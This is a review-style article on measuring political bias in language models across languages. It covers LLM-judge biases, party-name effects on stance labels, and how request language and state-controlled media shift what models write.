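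*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to eleven models in several languages and graded 14.5 per cent of the pairs as asymmetric. These pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction for all the models. The paper reports this imbalance separately from the neutral point, which is where the text a model writes in response to a neutral request falls between its cases for and against a position.

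If the same judge grades every pair of essays, any lean in the judge will push all eleven models' results the same way, so their agreement can't be counted as eleven independent confirmations. On climate change, another explanation is that the scientific evidence supports one side more strongly. That may be why an essay denying that humans are warming the planet is weaker, but it is a less likely reason for a weaker essay against a carbon tax.

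LLM judges also have biases unrelated to politics. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026), a survey of published work, lists sensitivity to the order of the answers, a bias toward longer answers, and a bias toward the judge's own writing. Researchers can control for order by grading each pair twice, with the essays swapped the second time. Length is harder to control for, because a shorter essay for one side may itself be a sign of unequal help.

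### When the measuring tool leans

In an Austrian experiment, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer tested whether party names bias coders. They attached party names to the statements at random, so one coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" with "We Greens" at the start, while another read it with the name of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). The coders rated the same words more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under the FPÖ's. The names of the two centrist parties made no difference.

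Vallejo Vera and Driggers had two GPT and two Llama models label the same German statements, once without a party name and once with each of the four parties' names. The Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the centre-left Social Democrats' name raised it by 6.7. The FPÖ's name raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. The party names had no systematic effect on a separate set of statements about less divisive subjects, so the problem seems to arise mainly where a model has learned to associate each party with particular positions.

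A classifier is sometimes right to use a party's name. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" means one thing from the Greens and another from the FPÖ, and a well-informed human would take that into account. But this can bias a cross-language comparison, because a model may have learned a lot about Austria's parties and very little about Slovenia's. It would then use the party's name to interpret vague sentences in German but label similar Slovenian ones neutral.

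A model's stance labels can be consistent and still differ from those of human coders. Across ten repeated runs, each model's labels were mostly consistent, with alphas close to or above 0.8. Agreement with the human coders was much lower, at 0.56 for the best model and 0.43 for the worst. GPT-4o's agreement with the coders was 0.68 when statements were attributed to the Social Democrats but 0.37 when the same statements were attributed to the FPÖ.

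The largest test of this kind used politicians' names instead of parties. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) had seven models classify sentences as positive, negative or neutral towards the politician they named. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news, chosen so that changing the name would not make the sentence false or ungrammatical. Across six languages (English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese), this produced nearly 25 million labels. Professional translators had supplied the French and Spanish versions, and native speakers checked machine translations into Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

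A model that judged only the wording would give a sentence the same label whichever name it contained. To measure departures from this, Elbouanani and colleagues calculated the entropy of each sentence's labels, a standard measure of how mixed they are, and averaged it over all the sentences. The average is zero if the name never changes the label. A sentence labeled negative for half the names and neutral for the rest has an entropy of 1 (using base-2 logarithms).

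No combination of model and language scored zero. The models tended to rate sentences more favourably when the politician named was from the left, centre-left or centre than from the right or far right. These differences were generally greater in larger models. They were also greater in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, except in Aya-Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, which showed stronger bias in Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

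The smaller differences in Arabic may come from less accurate classification rather than fairer treatment of politicians. In a preliminary test without worked examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B had an F1 of 0.65 in English and 0.38 in Arabic, while the larger Llama 3 70B scored 0.74 and 0.64. A model that misclassifies many sentences gives partly random labels, which shrink the average gap between politicians. The politicians were also mostly people whom Western media mention often, and the models may have learned less about them from Arabic text.

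Whatever its cause, this bias can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model writes an English article about Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, and an exact Arabic translation of it. A classifier with this bias would tend to rate the English version as more hostile to her, and a researcher might conclude that the model's writing is more hostile to the far right in English.

Elbouanani and colleagues partly remedied the problem by replacing each real politician's name with an invented one that matched the politician's gender, birth year and country. The labels became much more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. Women's names still got somewhat higher ratings, and Russian and other non-Western names somewhat lower ones.

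Information about the author can also affect a model's judgement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models rated their agreement with short statements, and all four gave lower ratings when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person from China". Ratings from the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner fell most, by 6 per cent overall and 24 per cent on politics and international relations. The study measured agreement, not stance classification, but the result is a good reason not to tell a model that is classifying stance where a suspected propaganda text came from.

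Even the midpoint of a judge's scale may be off. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested three LLM judges from different developers on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text, using a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. The judges barely differed on the balanced text, and their agreement across the study was high. The single balanced text may itself have leaned slightly left. If it didn't, zero on this scale is about 15 points from neutral, which is a large error relative to the scores of the seven models placed between +25 and +39.

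Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five models gave consistent verdicts when they judged the same content in different languages. The five datasets covered 25 languages in all, with each dataset in several of them. The tasks, which included question answering and summarising, were not political, and the models judged reference answers, so the right verdict was always "correct". Consistency across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. It was lower for languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

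That average makes the problem look worse than it is. When nearly every verdict is "correct", chance alone produces very high agreement, and a few scattered errors are enough to lower kappa. GPT-3.5 approved 98 per cent of the answers in one question-answering test and had a kappa of only 0.14, yet those two figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96 per cent of the time. The five models are also old. The unevenness between languages is the more useful finding because it distorts comparisons between them.

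### Correcting for known errors

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 articles in each of two languages, A and B, and half of each set leans right. A classifier finds more of the right-leaning articles in A than in B, but it also mislabels more of the other articles in A as right-leaning.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that truly lean right | 500 | 500 |
| Share of these that the classifier catches | 90% | 70% |
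| Share of the other 500 that it wrongly flags | 10% | 5% |
| Right-leaning articles caught | 450 | 350 |
| Other articles wrongly flagged | 50 | 25 |
| Total reported as right-leaning | 500 (50%) | 375 (37.5%) |

The report shows a 12.5-percentage-point gap between two sets of articles with the same political leaning. The 50 misses and 50 false alarms in language A happen to cancel out, but the errors in language B do not.

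Anyone who knows the error rates can undo the damage. The reported share equals the true share times the true-positive rate, plus the remaining share times the false-positive rate. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For language A, this is (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.50. For language B, it is (0.375 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.50. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

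The classifier's error rates have to be measured separately in each language. If the researcher had checked the classifier only in language A and applied those rates to both languages, the estimate for language B would have been (0.375 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 34 per cent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 37.5 per cent.

The rates are also estimates. If the 70 per cent comes from 100 right-leaning articles labelled by people, its 95 per cent margin of error is about 9 points either way, and the corrected share for language B could be anywhere from 44 to 58 per cent. With 400 such articles, the range narrows to between 47 and 54 per cent. The formula magnifies errors when the two rates are close together, and it is useless when they are equal, because the classifier then flags right-leaning articles no more often than others.

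### Designing a comparison

A sound study needs human-labelled samples in every language it compares, but researchers often skip this. Doğruöz and colleagues examined 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English, where the check was least necessary. Eight papers reported no direct check of the judge. Doğruöz and colleagues also recommend describing the human coders, including their command of the language and knowledge of the subject.

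Using several judges, preferably from different developers, is better than using one. Of the 33 papers, 15 relied on a single family of models. Fu and Liu found that combining judges made verdicts more consistent across languages. But agreement among judges can't reveal a bias they all share, as the balanced text in *PoliticsBench* illustrates. One way to look for a shared bias is to test every judge in every language on a few dozen texts, including balanced ones, with matching versions prepared by bilingual people. If a judge consistently scores the Turkish versions further right than the English ones, the size of the gap is an estimate of how much the language itself shifts that judge's scores.

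Both people and judges should read the original text where they can, because a translation may soften a slogan or lose an allusion that local readers would catch. Running the judge a second time with party labels removed and politicians' names replaced can show how much the measured stance depends on them. If the score changes a lot, someone who knows the country's politics has to decide whether the labels and names gave the judge useful context or just triggered an association.

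Researchers should publish the true-positive and false-positive rates for each language, along with the number of labelled texts used to estimate them, so that readers can correct for classification errors themselves. The labelled texts should resemble the ones under study. Error rates measured on party manifestos may not hold for campaign comments written by a language model, and a classifier that is accurate on German editorials may do much worse on German sarcasm.

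## How the language of the request changes what models write

In *Clash of Languages* (November 2026), Amayuelas and colleagues avoided part of the problem of unequal accuracy across languages by not using a common scale. They had each model write the case for a position, the case against it and a neutral account, all in one language, and then measured where the neutral account fell between the other two.

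### Placing a neutral text between two arguments

The experiment covered 11 models from nine developers, 16 languages and 14 topics, including democracy, immigration, healthcare and public transport. For each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for, ten against and ten neutral, about 74,000 in all.

The researchers assembled the requests from short phrases. One English request reads "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." To request the other side, they replaced "supporting" with "opposing", and for neutral requests they used words such as "regarding". Five sentence patterns, five aspects of each topic and five interchangeable words for each side give 125 possible requests per side, and the researchers used ten of them in each cell. They translated only these phrases, not the models'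 replies.

To place a neutral passage, an embedding model first turns every passage in the cell into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. A simple classifier then learns from the 20 argued passages which patterns in the numbers distinguish the case for from the case against. For each neutral passage, it gives a probability p that the passage belongs with the case for. The passage's score is

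score = 2p − 1

A passage that the classifier can't assign to either side has p = 0.5 and scores 0, and one with p = 0.7 scores +0.4. The researchers scored the passages with three embedding models, put the scores on a comparable scale and averaged them. A cell's neutral point is the average score of its ten neutral passages.

Because every cell has its own classifier, the method doesn't require anyone to define "left" in Thai. However, the neutral point can miss a shift that affects all three kinds of text. For example, a model's case for immigration, its case against and its neutral account might all be more hostile to immigrants in one language than in another. If the neutral account still falls at the same place between the two cases, the neutral point doesn't change, even though readers of one language see more hostile text. Two models with quite different politics could also have the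 same neutral point.

### Splitting up the variation

Variance measures how widely scores are spread. Amayuelas and colleagues divided the variance of the neutral passages among eight sources by treating each score as a sum:

score = μ + M + L + T + ML + MT + LT + MLT + ε

Here μ is the overall average, and M, L and T are adjustments for the model, the language and the topic. The terms with two or three letters are interactions, adjustments that apply only to a particular combination of these. ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

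| Term | What it captures | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| L | A language's shift on every topic and in every model | 1.01% |
| LT | A language's shift on one topic, common to all models | 6.42% |
| T | A topic's shift in every language and model | 3.13% |
| M | A model's shift in every language and on every topic | 0.04% |
| ML | A model's shift in one language, on every topic | 0.26% |
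| MT | A model's shift on one topic, in every language | 0.06% |
| MLT | A shift in one model, in one language, on one topic | 1.07% |
| ε | Differences among the ten neutral passages in a cell | 88.02% |

Systematic variance, which is everything except ε, makes up only 12 per cent of the total. The two language terms, L and LT, account for 62 per cent of the systematic variance, the topic term for 26 per cent, and the four terms that involve the model for 12 per cent. This is the basis for the paper's main claim that language explains about five times as much as the choice of model. The model's share includes both terms in which model and language interact, so this grouping doesn't favour language. However, the measure somewhat favours language because it can miss a model's overall political lean.

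The other 88 per cent of the variance lies within cells, among passages that one model wrote in one language on one topic in response to differently worded requests. Taking the square roots of these shares puts them on the same scale as the scores. On that scale, rewording the request typically shifts a passage's score about three and a half times as far as changing the language does. A difference between one article in Greek and one in English is therefore very weak evidence of an effect of language.

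Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the spread within cells to the wording of the requests. The spread was almost as large when five of the models always chose the most likely next word, so randomness in how models pick words does not explain it. But wording effects common to all 11 models account for at most 45 per cent of the spread. The rest presumably comes from wording effects specific to each model and from errors by the classifiers, each of which was trained on only 20 passages.

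Averages across all the models are much more reliable than results for a single model in one language on one topic. The researchers split the passages for each combination of model, language and topic into random halves, and estimated a reliability of 0.93 for the averages and 0.40 for a single combination.

### No language leans one way on everything

The LT term accounts for almost all of the language effect, so a language that moves neutral text one way on one topic often moves it the other way on another. The table below gives some of the averages across the 11 models. A positive number means that neutral passages in that language were closer to the case in favor than the average across the 16 languages. Zero is that average, so it does not necessarily indicate balanced text. One unit is roughly the standard deviation of scores for individual passages.

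| Topic (and the position argued for) | English | Japanese | Arabic | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy (democratic governance) | +0.52 | −0.96 | +0.71 | −0.31 |
| Gender (gender policies) | +0.23 | −0.40 | +0.30 | −0.47 |
| Immigration (migration flows) | −0.45 | −0.18 | +0.43 | −0.30 |
| Healthcare (medical services) | −0.70 | +0.22 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| AI regulation (algorithmic governance) | +0.01 | +0.49 | −0.11 | −0.44 |
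| Nationalism (national identity) | −0.46 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Average of all 14 topics | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.13 | −0.23 |

English and Japanese texts have the same average score, but their scores on democracy differ by almost one and a half units. Shifting all Japanese text by a fixed amount would therefore not help.

Thai has the most consistent lean, with neutral passages closer to the case against than the case for on 12 of the 14 topics. This isn't a lean to the right, because a shift against gender policies is conservative in most countries, but a shift against national identity or defence operations usually isn't.

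Gaps between languages can be large even on less contentious topics. On public transport, texts requested in Chinese and Portuguese were 1.2 units apart, in the same direction in all 11 models. The researchers had expected language to matter more on value-laden topics than on technical ones, but found no detectable difference.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tested whether the neutral points matched the beliefs of each language's speakers. They compared the points on 11 topics with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. No correlation survived a correction for multiple tests, so the comparison gives no evidence that a model takes on the opinions of a language's speakers. With only 16 languages, however, it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

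### Language or translation?

The pattern was similar across all eleven models, so no single developer can be responsible for it. The average scores of any ten models predicted those of the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61, and shuffling the language labels reduced that correlation to about zero.

The translations could explain the agreement between models, because every model received the same ones. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases once from English, and the researchers had no second version. If the Thai word it chose for "regarding" suggested slight disapproval, all 11 models would have responded to it, and their agreement would look just as strong.

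Amayuelas and colleagues tried to estimate how much translation could matter by comparing interchangeable words within each language. Replacing one such word with another moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, while changing the language moved it by 0.28 and changing the model by 0.09. They argue that a new translation would have to do much more than swap synonyms to explain the language effect.

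This is only partly reassuring. A new translation would change the topic's name, its aspects and the sentence patterns as well as that one word, and 0.16 is already more than half of 0.28. An audit with other models also found possible reversals of meaning in 29 of the 225 translated words that specify which side a model should take. Such an error could swap or blur the two ends of the scale. I would treat the finding that language matters five times as much as the model as specific to this set of translations until someone repeats the experiment with another set.

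Some of the English requests are themselves unclear. Only one of the five sentence patterns names the policy to argue for or against, and another produces requests such as "Prepare a report opposing climate change", to which a model might respond by attacking environmental policy or by calling for action to stop global warming. Such requests make the climate results hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, which barely changed when the researchers kept only the 1,390 cells whose two sides separated cleanly.

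Human readers agreed only modestly with the classifier's scores. Three people rated neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian on a five-point scale without seeing those scores. Their ratings of single passages correlated with the scores at 0.31 to 0.37, while the ratings of the two people who read the English passages correlated with each other at 0.64. Averaging by topic raised the correlations with the scores to between 0.51 and 0.77. These checks tested whether the method ranks topics sensibly within a language. Nobody compared passages on the same topic across languages, such as Greek and Russian, although that comparison matters most for the main claim.

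### Uneven help for the two sides

The earlier figure of 14.5 per cent for uneven pairs came from these same passages for and against, which made up 12,318 matched pairs. On gender, immigration and climate change, the models treated both sides evenly in only 60 to 75 per cent of pairs, compared with more than 82 per cent on each of the other topics. When the help was uneven, the models wrote the better text for the supporting side about 11 times as often as for the opposing side. On those three topics, the supporting side favours gender policies, migration and environmental policies.

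Part of the gap may come from the wording of the requests. A report "opposing gender equality" is a more extreme request than one opposing a particular gender policy, and a model may add caveats for that reason. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which model judges the pairs. On a subset of 2,419 pairs, the chosen judge, a Gemini model, rated about 14 per cent as uneven, while an OpenAI model rated about 3 per cent as uneven. Under both judges, the uneven pairs were concentrated on the same topics. Amayuelas and colleagues checked 12 of the disputed pairs by hand and agreed with the Gemini rating on 11, so the OpenAI judge probably missed real differences.

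Models also varied more here than on the neutral point. The share of even pairs ranged from 69 per cent for Aya-Expanse to 99.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, so the choice of model matters a good deal for someone who wants arguments on both sides.

### The same issues in English and Chinese

The language of the request had a smaller effect in a comparison with fixed issues and human-checked labels. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had two American and two Chinese models write about 60 issues taken from American and Chinese news. They combined each issue with 100 realistic writing tasks, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report, in both English and Chinese. An LLM judge labelled the stance of each text and matched human labels about equally well in the two languages.

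Changing the language of the request produced an average distance of 0.066 between the two sets of labels, on a scale where zero means identical. Changing from American to Chinese models produced an average distance of 0.056. Language had the larger effect on most issues about China, while the model's origin had the larger effect on most issues about the United States.

All four models wrote one-sidedly favourable text on Chinese issues more often in Chinese than in English. The share of such texts rose from 7 to 17 per cent for Llama 3.3 and from 11 to 30 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. On American issues, DeepSeek and Qwen wrote more negative texts in Chinese than in English, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama wrote slightly fewer.

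The gap between this result and the fivefold difference in *Clash of Languages* isn't surprising. Lim and Röttger grouped models by country and chose issues on which the two countries disagree, so the choice of model was more likely to affect the results. Their labels can also detect a model that is friendlier to Beijing in everything it writes, which the neutral point may miss.

### Ukrainian politics in Russian and Ukrainian

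In May 2019, Ukrainian civil society groups published a statement listing "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave the English version to ChatGPT 5.2 in two separate conversations, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian. In each, he asked the model to translate the statement, explain its political meaning and describe who had signed it.

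The two analyses largely agreed on the facts. Both noted that Zelensky had won 73 per cent of the vote and that no trade unions or business associations had signed. The Russian-language analysis called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" and their statement a "manifesto of limited sovereignty". The Ukrainian-language analysis called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" acting as "watchdogs" and their statement a "political declaration of conditions of loyalty". Smirnov connects the Russian vocabulary with Russian state media and suspects that the training data are the cause.

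The contrast is striking, but it comes from one conversation in each language about one document. Repeating the Russian conversation might have produced a milder analysis, and because rewording alone causes so much variation elsewhere, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to the language. Smirnov acknowledges this limit. He also had ChatGPT translate the statement before analysing it, so any slant in the translation could have carried over into the analysis.

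Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, ran a more controlled test on ten disputed claims about Ukraine, including the Kremlin's claims that Ukrainians and Russians are one people and that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime". They tested Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models that other developers had trained further from it. Lapa and MamayLM are meant for Ukrainian users and Saiga for Russian ones. The researchers asked each model, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, to divide 100 per cent between the Russian claim and the opposing, well-documented account. They phrased every question both as a formal analysis and as a casual query.

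When asked for a formal analysis in Russian, Lapa gave the documented account an average of 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70 for the original Gemma, 77.5 for MamayLM and 78 for Saiga. Training a model for a particular community evidently doesn't guarantee that it will reflect that community's politics, since Lapa, which was built for Ukrainians, resisted Russian claims least, and Saiga, which was built for Russian speakers, resisted them most.

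Kamińska and Klynina also conclude that Russian made Saiga reject the Kremlin's claims more strongly. This conclusion is less certain because they scored each model against the average of all four. Lapa fell further below the average in Russian than in the other languages, which would raise the others' relative scores even if their answers stayed the same.

The wording of the request also affected the answers. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave the documented account 75 per cent in the casual version but 35 per cent in the formal one, where it had just written that the evidence for a distinct nation was significantly stronger. On the annexation of Crimea, however, all four models gave the documented account 75 per cent in the formal Russian version. The test covers ten claims and variants of one base model, and the five repetitions add little because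 the settings made the models give the same percentages every time.

### Six models in a Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Swedish political issues before the country's parliamentary election in September 2026. The team, led by Chalmers University of Technology, combined 107 issues, such as a meat tax and leaving NATO, with 77 writing tasks in Swedish, such as essays, tweets and press releases. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, and the six models produced about 148,000 texts in total. An LLM judge rated each text on a five-point scale from wholly for to wholly against, or labelled it a refusal. The team had not yet finished checking the judge against human coders.

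With the neutral requests, GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mostly one-sided text in favour of the proposal on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

The wording of the requests may explain that last result. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already takes the proposal's side. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, but also +0.63 on making it possible to send children to prison. It seems more likely that the models argued for whatever proposal they were given than that they lean toward this combination of positions.

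Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the texts with the positions of the eight parties in parliament on 97 of the issues. All six models were nearest to the Social Democrats, the large centre-left party, but within each model, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction. In a Chalmers University of Technology press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics and that none can be said to support a party.

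"The middle" needs careful interpretation because the scoring can make a model look closer to parties with milder answers, whatever their politics. Each party's position counts as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and a balanced text counts as 0. A model that wrote only balanced text would therefore be one point from a party that agrees with a proposal and two points from a party that completely agrees. All the average distances fall between 1.45 and 1.92, so no model closely matches any party.

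Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it averaged +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. On a third legal gender, it averaged −0.46 and the others +0.83. A general habit of agreeing can't explain Grok's position, because it opposed a third legal gender but strongly supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92).

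A plain instruction had a larger effect than any of these defaults. The models wrote in favour of a proposal 83 to 93 per cent of the time when told it was a good idea, and against it at least 97 per cent of the time when told it was a bad idea.

### How a central average can hide the variation

A single model stands apart in the Swedish results, while the choice of model hardly matters in *Clash of Languages*. This difference may come from what each study compared the models with. Bruinsma and colleagues compared every model with the same proposals, which makes a conservative tendency on migration easy to see. Amayuelas and colleagues compared each model with its own arguments, so a model that is more conservative in all three kinds of text need not stand out. They also varied the language, while the Swedish team kept it fixed, so the Swedish results can't show whether the same models would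 stay near the middle in Polish or Arabic.

Opposite positions on single issues also cancel out in these averages. English neutral text leaned well toward the case for democratic governance and well toward the case against medical services, but its average over 14 topics was close to zero. Even Grok, which supported deporting people with dual citizenship and banning burqas in public, was equally far overall from the Social Democrats and the conservative Moderates, the leading parties of the two blocs. Questionnaire totals combine many issues too, which may be partly why Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language usually moved the totals by less than a point.

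Averaging over writing tasks hides just as much variation. Of Grok's 77 responses to the neutral requests about a third legal gender, 11 were wholly in favour, one was mostly in favour, 25 were balanced, 17 were mostly against, 20 were wholly against and three were refusals. The average of −0.46 corresponds to mild opposition, but a voter who asked for one text could have received a speech for the reform or a column attacking it, depending on the task.

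## How state-controlled media tilts models by language

Smirnov suspected that Russian state media had shaped ChatGPT's wording in Russian, but his two conversations could not test this. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of explanation with six linked studies, five of them about China.

A government that controls the press decides much of what newspapers publish and censors much of what would contradict them. State outlets usually let anyone read their articles for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block the programs that collect web pages. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the open web, so official wording makes up a larger share of that text than it would if people could publish freely. Because a model draws most heavily on text in the language of the request, a question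 in Chinese should produce more official wording than the same question in English.

State-controlled media can tilt a model's output without anyone planning it. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but predicts attempts in the future.

Waight and colleagues expect the strongest effect where a state publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language with few speakers abroad and little other text online. Turkmen fits this description well, but Spanish doesn't because no government controls more than a fraction of what people publish in it.

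*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, points out that most Russian web text comes from people subject to Russian law, although many Russian speakers live outside Russia. Russia in effect criminalises public disagreement with the state on LGBT rights, for example, so Russian text on that subject shows more agreement than there is among Russian speakers. The model's developers therefore filter their Russian data by topic as well as for state propaganda.

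### Official wording in the training text

Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, an open collection built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with two sets of what they call state-coordinated media. The first set contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the second contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

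A program searched documents for five-word sequences shared with state articles and counted a document as a match if its similarity to an article reached 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1. Two research assistants checked this cutoff by reading a sample of pairs. Of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged 86 per cent to involve copying and the other 95 per cent.

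About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent depending on the subject. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues note that the documents in the 1.64 per cent outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio compares state text found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large.

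Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked the state outlets' own sites would leave most of this text in place. Some of the other pages may quote an official statement in order to attack it, and the matching can't distinguish these from pages that endorse it. It also can't detect censorship, because it can't match articles that people were afraid to publish.

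Text in a public web archive such as Common Crawl doesn't always end up in a model. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, tested the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. When the researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But they couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of a covert Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta, which makes Llama, filters its data before training.

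Waight and colleagues ran a similar test on five commercial models. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, but not that the text changed what they write about politics.

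*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, repeats the test with ten newer models, and Messing, one of the researchers, reports much higher completion rates. Part of the increase may come from the procedure, since only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, and they were allowed longer replies. These changes don't affect the comparison within each model, and each still completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

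### Adding state news to a model

In the one study that changed the training text, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or random web text that matched neither. They then gave every version the same English training in following instructions and asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version with no extra Chinese text.

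After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese nearly 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that it was not and described China as a democracy. The version trained on 64,000 random web documents still described it as an autocratic state.

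This is causal evidence, because the versions differed only in the extra documents. But the other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, so part of the change presumably came from the additional Chinese text, whatever its content. The effect of the scripts is the difference between the version given them and the other two, which is smaller than the gap between 50 and 80 per cent.

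The experiment also doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that 6,400 articles could influence it strongly, and they were added near the end of its training, when new text tends to have the most influence. In a commercial model's training data, state articles are scattered among a vast number of other documents. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a plausible mechanism.

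The scripted articles also changed answers in other languages, including English. The changes were largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems overlap with simplified Chinese. If the same thing happens in commercial models, comparing their Chinese and English answers will understate the influence of state media, because the English answers will have been influenced too.

### The same question in Chinese and English

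With commercial models, the researchers could change only the question. They asked GPT-3.5 about political leaders, institutions and systems in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which answer was the original. The assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. On questions about China, they picked the one first written in Chinese 75.3 per cent of the time. On other subjects the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

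An LLM judge gave similar results for three other models, and the gap was wider in the larger ones. It rated the Chinese answers about China as more favourable 69 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

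The result held for questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Waight and colleagues took 822 of these from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In their sample of ChatGPT requests about Chinese politics, half asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30 per cent sought information or an opinion. Many users may therefore be passing the model's slant on to other readers under their own names.

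These audits show that changing the language changes a model's answers, but they don't establish that state media is the reason. English text about China, much of it written by foreign critics, has its own slant, and a model may also tailor its answers to the reader that the language suggests. Some researchers trace political bias to post-training instead. Waight and colleagues themselves say that the case for state media's influence rests on how well the audits fit with the other studies.

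All the models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. *Model Audit*, also on the companion website, put 828 questions about six countries to nine models that were current or recent in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A panel of six LLM judges compared the answers. Every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

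DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap, with the Chinese answer winning 59 per cent of the time, but only because its English answers were already full of praise. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the Chinese government's own phrase. *Cross-Model Audit* also compared models with one another in the same language and combined the results into a single ranking, as chess ratings do with games. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out as the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model, which the gap between languages alone would not show.

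### Press freedom in 37 countries

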